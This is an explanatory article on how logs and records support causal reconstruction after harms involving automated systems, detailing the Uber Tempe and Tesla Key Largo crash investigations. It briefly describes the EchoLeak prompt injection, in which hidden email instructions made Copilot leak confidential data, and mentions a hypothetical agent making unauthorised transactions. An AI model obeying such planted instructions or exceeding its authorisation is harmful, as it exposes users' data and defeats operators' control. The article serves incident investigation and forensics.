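# What investigations of AI-involved deaths reveal about logging and forensic reconstruction

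## What investigators need to establish a cause

Causal reconstruction means finding out, after a harm, which conditions and decisions produced it and whether it would have happened without them. Investigators have long done this for ships, trains and aircraft. Physical evidence such as a skid mark or a cracked weld remains without anyone planning to keep it, and a driver can answer questions. Automated systems are harder to investigate because their decisions leave only the traces that someone chose to record. The label that a car's software gave to a shape in the road, or the text that a chatbot received before it replied, is gone within moments unless an engineer arranged beforehand to store it.

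Eight cases or groups of cases, from 1985 to 2026, show how much investigators could establish from the surviving records. Five involve deaths: the crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018; a Tesla crash in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019; crashes in 2024 of Fords running BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road; radiation overdoses from the Therac-25 cancer treatment machine between 1985 and 1987; and the suicide of a teenager after long conversations with ChatGPT, the subject of the lawsuit Raine v. OpenAI. Reports about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, describe injuries. Nobody died in the wrongful arrests that followed facial recognition searches, or when AI agents attacked real computer systems during tests in 2026. The arrests and attacks are included because investigating them also requires evidence of what a system produced,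 how people interpreted it, and whether the harm depended on it.

### The counterfactual test

The usual test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened if that one thing had been different. Suppose a woman arrives late for work because her phone alarm did not wake her and she missed the 7:40 train. She would have caught the train if the alarm had woken her, so the alarm counts as a cause. If the railway had cancelled the 7:40, she would have been late anyway, and the alarm would not be a cause. The test also allows several causes. If she went to bed at three and would have woken without an alarm after a full night's sleep, her late night is a cause too. She needs records to apply the test, because without them she can only guess why the alarm did not wake her. The phone's settings would show whether she set it for seven in the morning or seven in the evening, and a log would show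 whether it rang and she switched it off half asleep.

Why-Because Analysis, an accident investigation method from the German research group RVS, is based on the counterfactual test of causation that the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 and credited to David Hume. The analyst takes two events, A and B, and asks whether B would still have occurred if A had not and everything else had stayed the same. Under the RVS instructions, A is a necessary causal factor only if the answer is no, so A is ruled out even if B only could have occurred without it. The analyst repeats this for other pairs of events and draws the results as a graph of boxes and arrows.

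Lawyers know the same idea as the but-for test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the dominant explicit test for factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The test fails when each of two causes was sufficient alone. If two people set separate fires and either fire would have destroyed the house, the house would still have burned with only one of them. Neither fire passes the test, yet courts hold both people liable. A crash involving a distracted driver and software that fails to brake is usually an easier case. If either an attentive driver or a working brake command would have prevented the crash, both failures count as causes under the test, and finding one does not rule out the other.

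The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB's) *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* defines a contributing factor as one without which the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious, where "probably" means a likelihood above 66 per cent. Australian civil courts require more than 50 per cent. But the ATSB also accepts a factor that probably produced another contributing factor, so its investigators can work backwards from a crash to a driver's inattention to the training that allowed it. If three such links each have a likelihood of 70 per cent, and the first factor could have affected the crash only through them, the likelihood for the whole chain is about 34 per cent. A safety agency can therefore name a remote management decision as a contributing factor on evidence that would not persuade a civil court that the decision caused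 the death.

### The kinds of record

Some of the records come from systems built on language models, and some terms are specific to these systems. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it work towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. That software, called the scaffold, supplies the model's instructions, memory and tools and carries out its actions. A transcript is the full text of what a model received and produced in a conversation or an agent run. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms in much the same way. It distinguishes agents from chatbots, which may also have tools but use them mainly to fulfil particular user requests.

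The distinction between model and scaffold matters for finding causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because faulty scaffold code shows it only some of the error messages. From the transcript alone, this can look like poor reasoning by the model. The scaffold's logs can show that the model never received some of the messages.

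Five kinds of record bear on a cause, in cars as in agents.

| Kind of record | What it holds | Examples from a car | Examples from an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Inputs, outputs and actions in order of time | Speed, steering, braking, warnings | Prompts, tool calls, results from tools |
| Internal state record | What the system computed between input and action | The class assigned to an object, the path predicted for it | Written reasoning, activity inside the model |
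| Configuration record | Versions, settings, instructions and permissions in force | Software version, features switched on | Model version, standing instructions, access rights |
| Operator record | What the human in charge saw and did | Video of the driver | Approvals, corrections, what the screen displayed |
| Organisational record | Earlier decisions by the company or agency | Risk assessments, driver training | Test results, change logs, the decision to deploy |

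An event log can show that a car did not brake. The software may have missed the obstacle, detected it but misjudged its path, or recognised the danger and left the braking to the driver. Each cause needs a different repair, and investigators need a record of the software's internal state to tell them apart. For a language model, the nearest everyday equivalent is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, though Ezell and colleagues caution that this text does not always match the reasoning that produced the action. Organisational records let investigators trace causes further back in time. The ATSB sorts safety factors into five levels, from the events of the accident through individual actions, local conditions and risk controls up to organisational influences. It encourages investigators to look at the upper levels because changes there can improve safety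 the most.

Unlike a wrecked bridge, software can be run again after an incident. In a replay, investigators feed the recorded inputs back into the system to see whether it behaves the same way, then change one input and look for a difference. This turns the counterfactual test into an experiment, but it depends on the configuration record. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists what can change the result even when the input is identical: the model version, the settings, the random seed, the contents of any database the system searches, and the state of its tools. The provider may also update or withdraw a model without notice before the investigation, so that the system under test is no longer the one that did the harm. The paper calls for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and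 the exact version and configuration that produced it, and describes this as something the field lacks.

### Four questions to ask of any case

To establish a cause, investigators need to know what was recorded, who held the record, whether it survived, and whether an outsider could read it. A problem with any one of these can stop an investigation, even if the other three are sound.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence from AI systems by how quickly it disappears. The working memory of the chips that run a model comes first, since new data may overwrite it within a single request. The assembled text that the model received, including any documents the system looked up, comes second and usually vanishes with the request if nobody logged it. Ordinary logs last longer, but the main difficulty is often that they may not exist. The model and its training data are the most stable, and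 they usually stay with the company that built the model. The people first affected by an incident therefore often can't get the evidence that could best explain it.

The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical case. A financial firm uses another company's AI agent, which begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the logs, the instructions and the records of tool use. It can show, with medium confidence, that a suspect document in the agent's database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The provider holds the model and its training data, and traces the behaviour with high confidence to corrupted training examples. A regulator with only the agent's outputs can show that the behaviour was systematic but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the data it was given, and then learns that the provider has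 already updated the model. The case is tidy because it is invented, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated its procedure across a body of real investigations. But the central point does not depend on the details of the case. Three competent investigators can reach conclusions of very different strength about the same event because they hold different records.

An organisation may delete a record at the end of its retention period, before anyone knows that there is something to investigate. If the record survives, it needs a chain of custody, which documents who has held it and what they did to it. Without one, an opponent can argue that someone altered the record.

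Aviation has standing answers to all four questions, which is why people who want better records from AI usually point to the flight recorder. Large commercial aircraft carry two, one for data and one for sound. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. According to its guide *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, the data recorder in a new aircraft must track at least 88 parameters, such as altitude, airspeed and heading, while the voice recorder captures speech, engine noise and alarms. Both can withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity and half an hour at 1,100 degrees Celsius. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the aircraft's operator must preserve the recorders and related documents until the NTSB takes custody or releases them, and the NTSB extracts the data in its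 own laboratory. Recordings have still been lost, because voice recorders had to keep only the last two hours. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco, descended to 100 feet and flew over aircraft waiting there. Newer sound had overwritten the cockpit recording before the airline's officials learned how serious the event was. The NTSB listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018 and has counted at least 14 more since, according to the US aviation regulator's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (FAA, 2026). The rule raises the minimum to 25 hours for newly built aircraft, at an extra cost of no more than about $5,200 per recorder.

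### How the facts become public

The public learns the facts about an accident mainly through lawsuits, reports to regulators, and safety investigations that assign no blame.

The NTSB, the leading American safety investigator, determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) states in the front matter that the agency does not assign fault or blame. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, investigators can subpoena documents, testimony and personal electronic devices, and the NTSB alone decides when and how evidence is tested. It may publish a company's confidential information when a key finding depends on it. Manufacturers can join an investigation as "parties" and lend their engineers, but they may not send lawyers or people who represent claimants or insurers.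 The form that parties sign forbids them to withhold relevant information from the NTSB.

This arrangement gives investigators expert help with systems that few outsiders understand, but it is somewhat unfair. *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, by a lawyer writing for the American pilots' association AOPA, points out that manufacturers comment on the final report, while pilots and bereaved families rarely become parties and rarely see the evidence until the investigation is over. The NTSB's remit includes every civil aircraft accident in the United States but only "selected" highway accidents. It is limited to transport, so it excludes a death that follows conversations with a chatbot.

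The separation from blame also applies in court. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. The ATSB's reason for such a separation is that findings people associate with liability can hinder learning. The current Code of Federal Regulations applies the bar only to the Board's own report, which contains the probable cause, and expressly lets litigants use the factual reports that individual investigators write. A family that sues can therefore use those factual reports, but it has to prove the cause itself. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a federal court in Washington state struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, despite the argument that the facts in the report were admissible.

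Lawsuits uncover evidence largely through discovery, the legal process by which each side obtains evidence held by the other. Discovery can cover internal emails, source code and the sworn testimony of engineers, and it is available for any kind of product. It is well suited to showing what a company knew and when. But it starts only if someone sues, it is expensive, and a settlement can end it before the public sees anything. Judges can also restrict who sees the material, which may keep engineers at other companies from learning what happened even when the lawyers do. The U.S. Code requires such restrictions for cockpit recordings. A court that orders disclosure must limit the recording's use to that one proceeding and can admit it as evidence only under seal.

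Reports to a regulator can cover far more events than the other two routes, and they do not have to wait for an investigation or lawsuit to finish. Large numbers of reports can reveal a pattern that no single investigation would show. They are weak evidence of cause, because the company that files a report is often the one whose product is in question, and a short form has little room for logs. Public databases of AI incidents, which rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, provide even less evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes of the same automated vehicle that a database might file under the same harm and technical cause, even though one involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign.

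They find the same gap in the public notices about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The notices describe the attack, but without the activity logs and reasoning text, an outsider cannot tell whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for its user's request or recognized that they came from someone else and followed them anyway.

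## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: a timed record of the software's decisions

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph and she died at the scene. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, which was driving the second lap of a test route. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

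In Tempe, investigators had a record of how the car's software interpreted its input, whereas the public notices about EchoLeak left outsiders to guess how the assistant had interpreted its input. Uber gave the NTSB data for the car's whole 39 minutes on public roads, plus a playback of the sensor readings, and investigators built a timeline from them. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the chief of staff of Uber's group and a technical director from Volvo as members of the team that examined the software. The public got a short account in May 2018 and the full sequence only in November 2019, when the NTSB released more than 400 pages of documents, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers*.

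### What the log recorded

The car located objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" (anything it could not identify), then predicted where the object would go. The NTSB published a table of every change in classification and prediction, condensed here.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Other events |
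|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | Lidar detects her |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
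| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer possible; emergency recognised; suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away and tracked her until the car hit her, but the software failed to predict her path. It normally based a prediction partly on an object's tracking history, the record of its earlier positions. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it dropped that history and treated the object as new. After each change, it had in effect only one position for Herzberg, which was not enough to show which way she was walking.

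Even when the software kept the same classification long enough to build up some history, it predicted the wrong path because it treated any vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane as following the lane. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and doing so would have helped only partly. The software did not assign people outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict a crossing only from their measured movement, and only while it continued to classify them as pedestrians.

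The log also explains why the car slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph before Vasquez touched the wheel. The software had planned this deceleration 3.6 seconds before impact because the route turned right at the next junction. An investigator with only the speeds might have mistaken it for a late attempt to brake for Herzberg. Because of a slight communication delay, the data do not show whether the gradual slowdown planned 0.2 seconds before impact began before Vasquez took over.

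### The rules behind the log

The table shows that the car did not brake hard in the last 1.2 seconds before impact, but it doesn't show why, and the official explanation changed during the investigation. In its *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, the NTSB wrote that the system recognized the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact. Citing Uber, it wrote that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving. It also wrote that the system was not designed to alert the operator.

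The NTSB later described a more complicated rule. The software defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or jerk, the rate of change of deceleration, above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). It then held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take control. No alert sounded when the delay began. If the danger remained after the delay, the software braked up to its limits, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary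 extreme manoeuvres.

Both explanations fit the lack of hard braking, but they require different fixes. If emergency braking had been off, Uber could have switched it on. The software instead had a rule that delayed braking and ruled out hard braking that would only soften an impact, so Uber had to remove both restrictions. Investigators needed Uber's documents and engineers to determine which explanation was correct.

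The table alone also does not explain the lost tracking history. It shows the predicted path returning to "stationary" after most changes of class, which could be a malfunction or a rule. Uber's account of the design established that it was a rule. The system reported no faults during the trip, and Uber's other Volvo XC90s ran the same software, so the weakness was not limited to this car.

### Whether the car could have stopped

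The log contains enough data to estimate when braking could still have saved Herzberg. This estimate is illustrative and is not an NTSB finding. A car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 44 mph (19.7 metres per second) and the system's braking limit of 7 m/s², that is about 28 metres. Based on the speeds in the table, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision, and about 22 metres from it at 1.2 seconds. Braking at the limit would therefore have stopped the car in time if it had begun 2.6 seconds before impact, but not if it had begun at 1.2 seconds.

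The limit on jerk reduces the margin. If braking could build up at only 5 m/s³, it would take 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and the stopping distance from 2.6 seconds before impact would rise to about 42 metres, still less than the 50 available. Because the car could have stopped within the limits on both deceleration and jerk, the software would not have treated the situation as an emergency, and the one-second delay would not have applied. All this assumes that the software had correctly predicted Herzberg's path by 2.6 seconds before impact. It had been detecting her for three seconds by then, so a prediction based on her whole track seems feasible, but the arithmetic doesn't prove that the prediction would have been correct.

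Removing action suppression alone would have reduced the impact speed only slightly, from 39 mph to about 35, because the jerk limit would still have slowed the build-up of braking. Had the car braked at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, with no build-up, it would have hit her at about 18 mph. The car could brake harder than its software allowed. Tempe police calculated that it could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres. In theory, it could have stopped just short of her even from 1.2 seconds, but only if the brakes had reached full force instantly, which real brakes do not. After the crash, Uber dropped action suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and let the system brake hard to reduce the severity of an impact.

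Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software, which kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed and allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber reported to the NTSB that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The replay is good evidence that the crash was avoidable with the same sensors, but weaker evidence about any single fault, because Uber had changed several things at once and ran the test itself.

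The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's design disabled whenever the computer was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that this was because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system active, in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a standard XC90 on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

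### What the other records added

Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet on the dashboard, which showed the car's route and let her flag problems, and that she had not been using either of her phones. But the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash, and that it had displayed nothing that needed a response.

Police obtained a search warrant for the safety driver's phones and served warrants on Hulu, Netflix and Google, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The records showed that her account had streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the entire trip. The streaming records alone don't prove that she was watching, but a camera facing her recorded where she looked, although the phone was out of its view. The NTSB found that while the car was moving, she spent 34 percent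 of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone before setting off. In the nearly three minutes before the crash she looked there 23 times. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the first lap. She last looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

The police report put the driver's final upward look at 0.5 seconds before impact, according to *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming 'The Voice' on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018). Even video needs interpretation, and the forward-facing video was misleading about how visible Herzberg was. She appears in it only about 2 seconds before impact, which might suggest that no driver could have seen her in time. Four nights after the crash, police placed an officer with a bicycle at the scene under the same lighting. A second officer, driving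 the car at 5 mph, could see the first from 637 feet away. The second officer was moving slowly and knew what to look for, so the distance is generous, but NTSB investigators who were there also judged visibility to be considerably better than in the video.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The police also concluded that the crash would not have happened if Vasquez had been watching the road, according to KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018). Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects that the police ignored the well-documented drop in performance among people who supervise self-driving cars. Although this doesn't undermine the finding that Vasquez wasn't looking, it does weaken the claim that she would certainly have stopped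 in time, since someone who has watched a computer drive the same route dozens of times may react more slowly than someone who is steering.

Volvo's standard control modules in the car also stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, most of which duplicated data in Uber's log. Investigators compared the overlapping data on the car's motion and found them consistent. This gave them a independent check on a log supplied by the company under investigation, but only for how the car had moved. The Volvo modules had no data on how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, and the module that logs Volvo's own driver assistance had recorded nothing because Uber's system had switched that assistance off. The NTSB relied on data from Uber for the changes in Herzberg's classification and the predicted paths.

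### The causes the NTSB named

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. This finding had the strongest support because the video, streaming records and tablet data came from different sources and agreed. In July 2023 she agreed to plead guilty to endangerment.

The agency also named three contributing failures at Uber, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The evidence for these failures came from interviews and company records, which a car's logs could not contain.

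The design rules were the central evidence of inadequate risk assessment. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and its training course covered such crossings. The company plainly knew of the hazard, yet its software did not properly allow for it. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that Uber's self-driving group had a technical system safety team but no formal safety plan and no manager for operational safety.

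The NTSB based its finding of poor operator oversight partly on a lack of records. Uber said that managers spot-checked videos of operators, but it could not document how often, because it recorded a check only when the check found a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. No one could tell from Uber's records whether an operator with no recorded violations had been checked at all.

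The third failure was the lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying close attention to a system that rarely fails. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one in autumn 2017, and Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. These facts come from staffing and trip records. The link to the crash rests on general research into how people monitor automation, and the car's recordings can't show whether a second operator would have made her look up.

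The agency also named two contributing factors outside the company. Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired, a finding based on sensor data and a blood test, and Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient. The state did not require companies to apply if they tested with a person in the car.

Visual Expert criticises the NTSB for not listing the driving software among the causes. The criticism is sound under the but-for test, because the crash would not have happened, whatever Vasquez was doing, if the software had predicted Herzberg's path in time and braked. The NTSB did describe the software's failures in its findings, but it treated them as expected in an experimental system and faulted Uber for not guarding against them. That is a reasonable choice for an agency whose purpose is to recommend changes, but a reader who sees only the statement of probable cause will learn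 about the phone and not about the lost tracking history.

Investigators could separate these causes because the car was a development vehicle. Uber recorded ten camera views for the entire trip, along with how the software classified nearby objects and where it predicted they would go. Its engineers regularly reviewed the footage to improve the software. Cars sold to the public record far less, and after the 2024 crashes of Fords running BlueCruise, investigators found recordings that were missing or too short.

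## Tesla in Key Largo, 2019: crash data the manufacturer said it did not have

The Tesla that killed Naibel Benavides Leon was a customer's car, not a test vehicle, but it too recorded what its software detected before the crash. Police asked Tesla for crash data within weeks, and her family's lawyers asked in 2023, but neither got this recording from the company. Outside experts recovered it from the car's computer in late 2024.

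On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida, on Card Sound Road, a two-lane road with little lighting. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's partial driving automation, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Its cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on roads like this one, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. Her family sued Tesla in 2021 and Angulo sued in 2022, and a federal court in Miami combined the cases as Benavides v. Tesla.

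### What happened to the collision snapshot

After a crash, a Tesla's computer compresses video, sensor readings and Autopilot data into one file, which the company calls a collision snapshot, and sends it to Tesla over a mobile network. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla's system normally lists the file in an index under the ID of the car's Autopilot computer, then unpacks it and spreads the contents across its servers under a second ID for the trip. Tesla can use the contents to make an "augmented video", which shows what the software detected and what it planned to do. The snapshot is therefore an internal state record, like the table of classifications from Tempe.

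McGee's car sent its snapshot to Tesla within about three minutes of the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, report from court records that Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receipt. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, marking the file for deletion. Witnesses described this as standard practice for Teslas. Tesla then had the only copy that anyone could open by ordinary means.

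Corporal David Riso, who investigated the death for the Florida Highway Patrol, testified that he asked a Tesla lawyer in May 2019 whether he needed a subpoena. He said the lawyer told him to send a letter instead and dictated what to put in it. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) quotes this testimony and reports that Tesla sent him call logs and the owner's manual, but no data from the Autopilot computer. The article openly takes the family's side, and the judge did not accept its conclusion that Tesla hid the data on purpose.

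In June, Riso took the touchscreen computer and the Autopilot computer from the wreck to a Tesla service centre in Coral Gables. A technician connected the touchscreen computer to another Tesla, copied some data to a thumb drive and told Riso that the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the Autopilot computer had transmitted data during the visit.

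When the family's lawyers asked for the crash data in May 2023, Tesla produced video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs but said it could not find a snapshot. It said it had searched its servers for both IDs, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. But a missing index entry is weak evidence that a file never arrived, and the car's computer still held the confirmation from Tesla's servers.

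Nobody has publicly explained why the search failed. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy. Law360 reported testimony from David Shoemaker, who manages the team, that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, and that he did not know how or why. But the district court found that Tesla had the snapshot on its servers all along. These accounts are compatible if someone removed only the index entries or one of several copies, but that is a guess, because the court did not determine what had happened on the servers.

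### Why the experts worked on a copy

In August 2024 the family's lawyers obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for more than five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The lawyers' adviser, a hacker known as greentheonly who had spent years extracting data from wrecked Teslas, strongly objected.

The objection comes from how computers delete files. Deleting a file usually removes only the record of where its contents are stored and frees that space for reuse. The contents stay on the chip until the computer writes over them, so a deleted file can survive for years while the computer is switched off. Once switched on, the computer starts recording new logs and may install an update, either of which can overwrite the file. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the family, said that switching on the Autopilot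 computer would start automatic processes of this kind in the same memory that held the snapshot. The snapshot had already survived one such risk at the service centre in 2019.

Investigators avoid the danger by making a forensic copy, which reproduces every bit on the memory chip without starting the car's software. An ordinary copy includes only the files that the system still lists, but a forensic copy also includes the supposedly empty space where deleted files remain. Experts can search the copy and start again if they make a mistake, and the other side can check their work against the untouched original.

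Within minutes of opening the forensic copy, Greentheonly found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Electrek reports that Moore also found the snapshot's file name, its location on Tesla's servers and its checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of a file almost certainly changes its checksum, so a match could show that a file on Tesla's servers was the one the car had sent. According to Electrek, Tesla eventually produced the original file, with logs that recorded its arrival at 6:16 p.m. Pacific time, two minutes after the crash. Electrek places this in May 2025, before a hearing on sanctions, but the court had already ruled on sanctions in April, so Electrek's chronology is doubtful.

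### Custody by an interested party

The family asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to punish Tesla by entering judgment against it or treating the alleged defect in Autopilot as proven. She refused. She did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had meant to avoid producing the data, nor was she persuaded that it had deliberately tried to destroy any. She noted that the family had received everything it had requested three months before the trial. But she found a "negligent failure" to locate the snapshot and ordered Tesla to pay the family's costs for recovering and testing it. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy". CleanTechnica (2025) reports that in October 2025 a state judge in a separate Florida death case found that Tesla had wilfully disregarded discovery orders.

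Even if Tesla was only careless in Key Largo, the arrangement was a poor way to keep evidence. Tesla had the most at stake in what the snapshot showed, and it held the only readable copy. Nobody outside the company, including the police and the family, could tell a careless search from an honest but unlucky one or a deliberate refusal. An automatic receipt to the car's owner or the police would have exposed the mistake in 2019, because Tesla could hardly have claimed that the file never arrived.

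The family got around Tesla's control of the data because the police had kept the hardware and a few people outside the company knew how to read it. Families in other cases may have neither advantage. Insurers often sell wrecked cars for salvage, and Mike Nelson, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), has seen the parts end up all over North America. In the same article, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer, advises owners to let nobody touch the car's computer after a serious crash and to document the chain of custody for its memory card. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access, and that he could not extract the data if the same crash happened today. Tesla accounts for a large share of the driver-assistance crashes reported to the US regulator, so the problem extends well beyond this lawsuit.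 Automatic deletion poses a similar risk for the logs of AI agents.

### What the recovered data showed

Greentheonly used the snapshot to make an augmented video, which the jury saw. In it, the software detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. It plans a path straight through the Tahoe. At 62 mph, or about 91 feet per second, a car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The table adds three other points from the court record and assumes constant speed.

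| Event | Distance from impact (feet) | Time before impact (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Junction in clear view, as McGee acknowledged | At least 1,000 | At least 11 |
| Radar detects the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | More than 350 | More than 3.8 |
| Video shows a vehicle detected | 170 | 1.9 |
| Autopilot switches itself off | About 150 | 1.65 |
| Video shows a pedestrian detected | 116 | 1.3 |

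Smith told the jury that the snapshot was "amazingly helpful" to Tesla because it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been paying attention. Brett Schreiber, the family's lead lawyer, argued that it showed that the car failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

The best support for Tesla's argument is that McGee had a view from 1,000 feet away, which gave him at least 11 seconds to react. According to the court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he admitted that nothing prevented him from avoiding the crash. Both sides agreed that he could have avoided it or made it less severe by doing what Autopilot requires of a driver. His inattention is therefore a cause under the but-for test, and the snapshot was not needed to establish that. Minutes after the crash, he told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and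 was looking down.

The family's argument about a warning depends on how early the car could have given one. In a rough calculation that is not from the trial, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 62 mph covers about 136 feet before braking, then needs about 160 feet to stop on a dry road with firm braking. With a warning at 170 feet, the car would still have hit the Tahoe at about 55 mph. A warning at 350 feet could have prevented the crash if McGee had braked within about two seconds, which is quick for someone reaching towards the floor. The family's argument is therefore stronger if the radar data are right than if it relies on the detections in the video.

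The car also had automatic emergency braking that worked at speeds up to 90 mph, but it did not activate, and the parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled it. Moore acknowledged that he had never firmly concluded that it should have activated. Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that the system was designed only for obstacles in the car's lane, and that tests of the most advanced cars of 2019 found none that could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, adds that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false alarms and could lead to rear-end collisions. Uber had given a similar reason for delaying its test car's braking.

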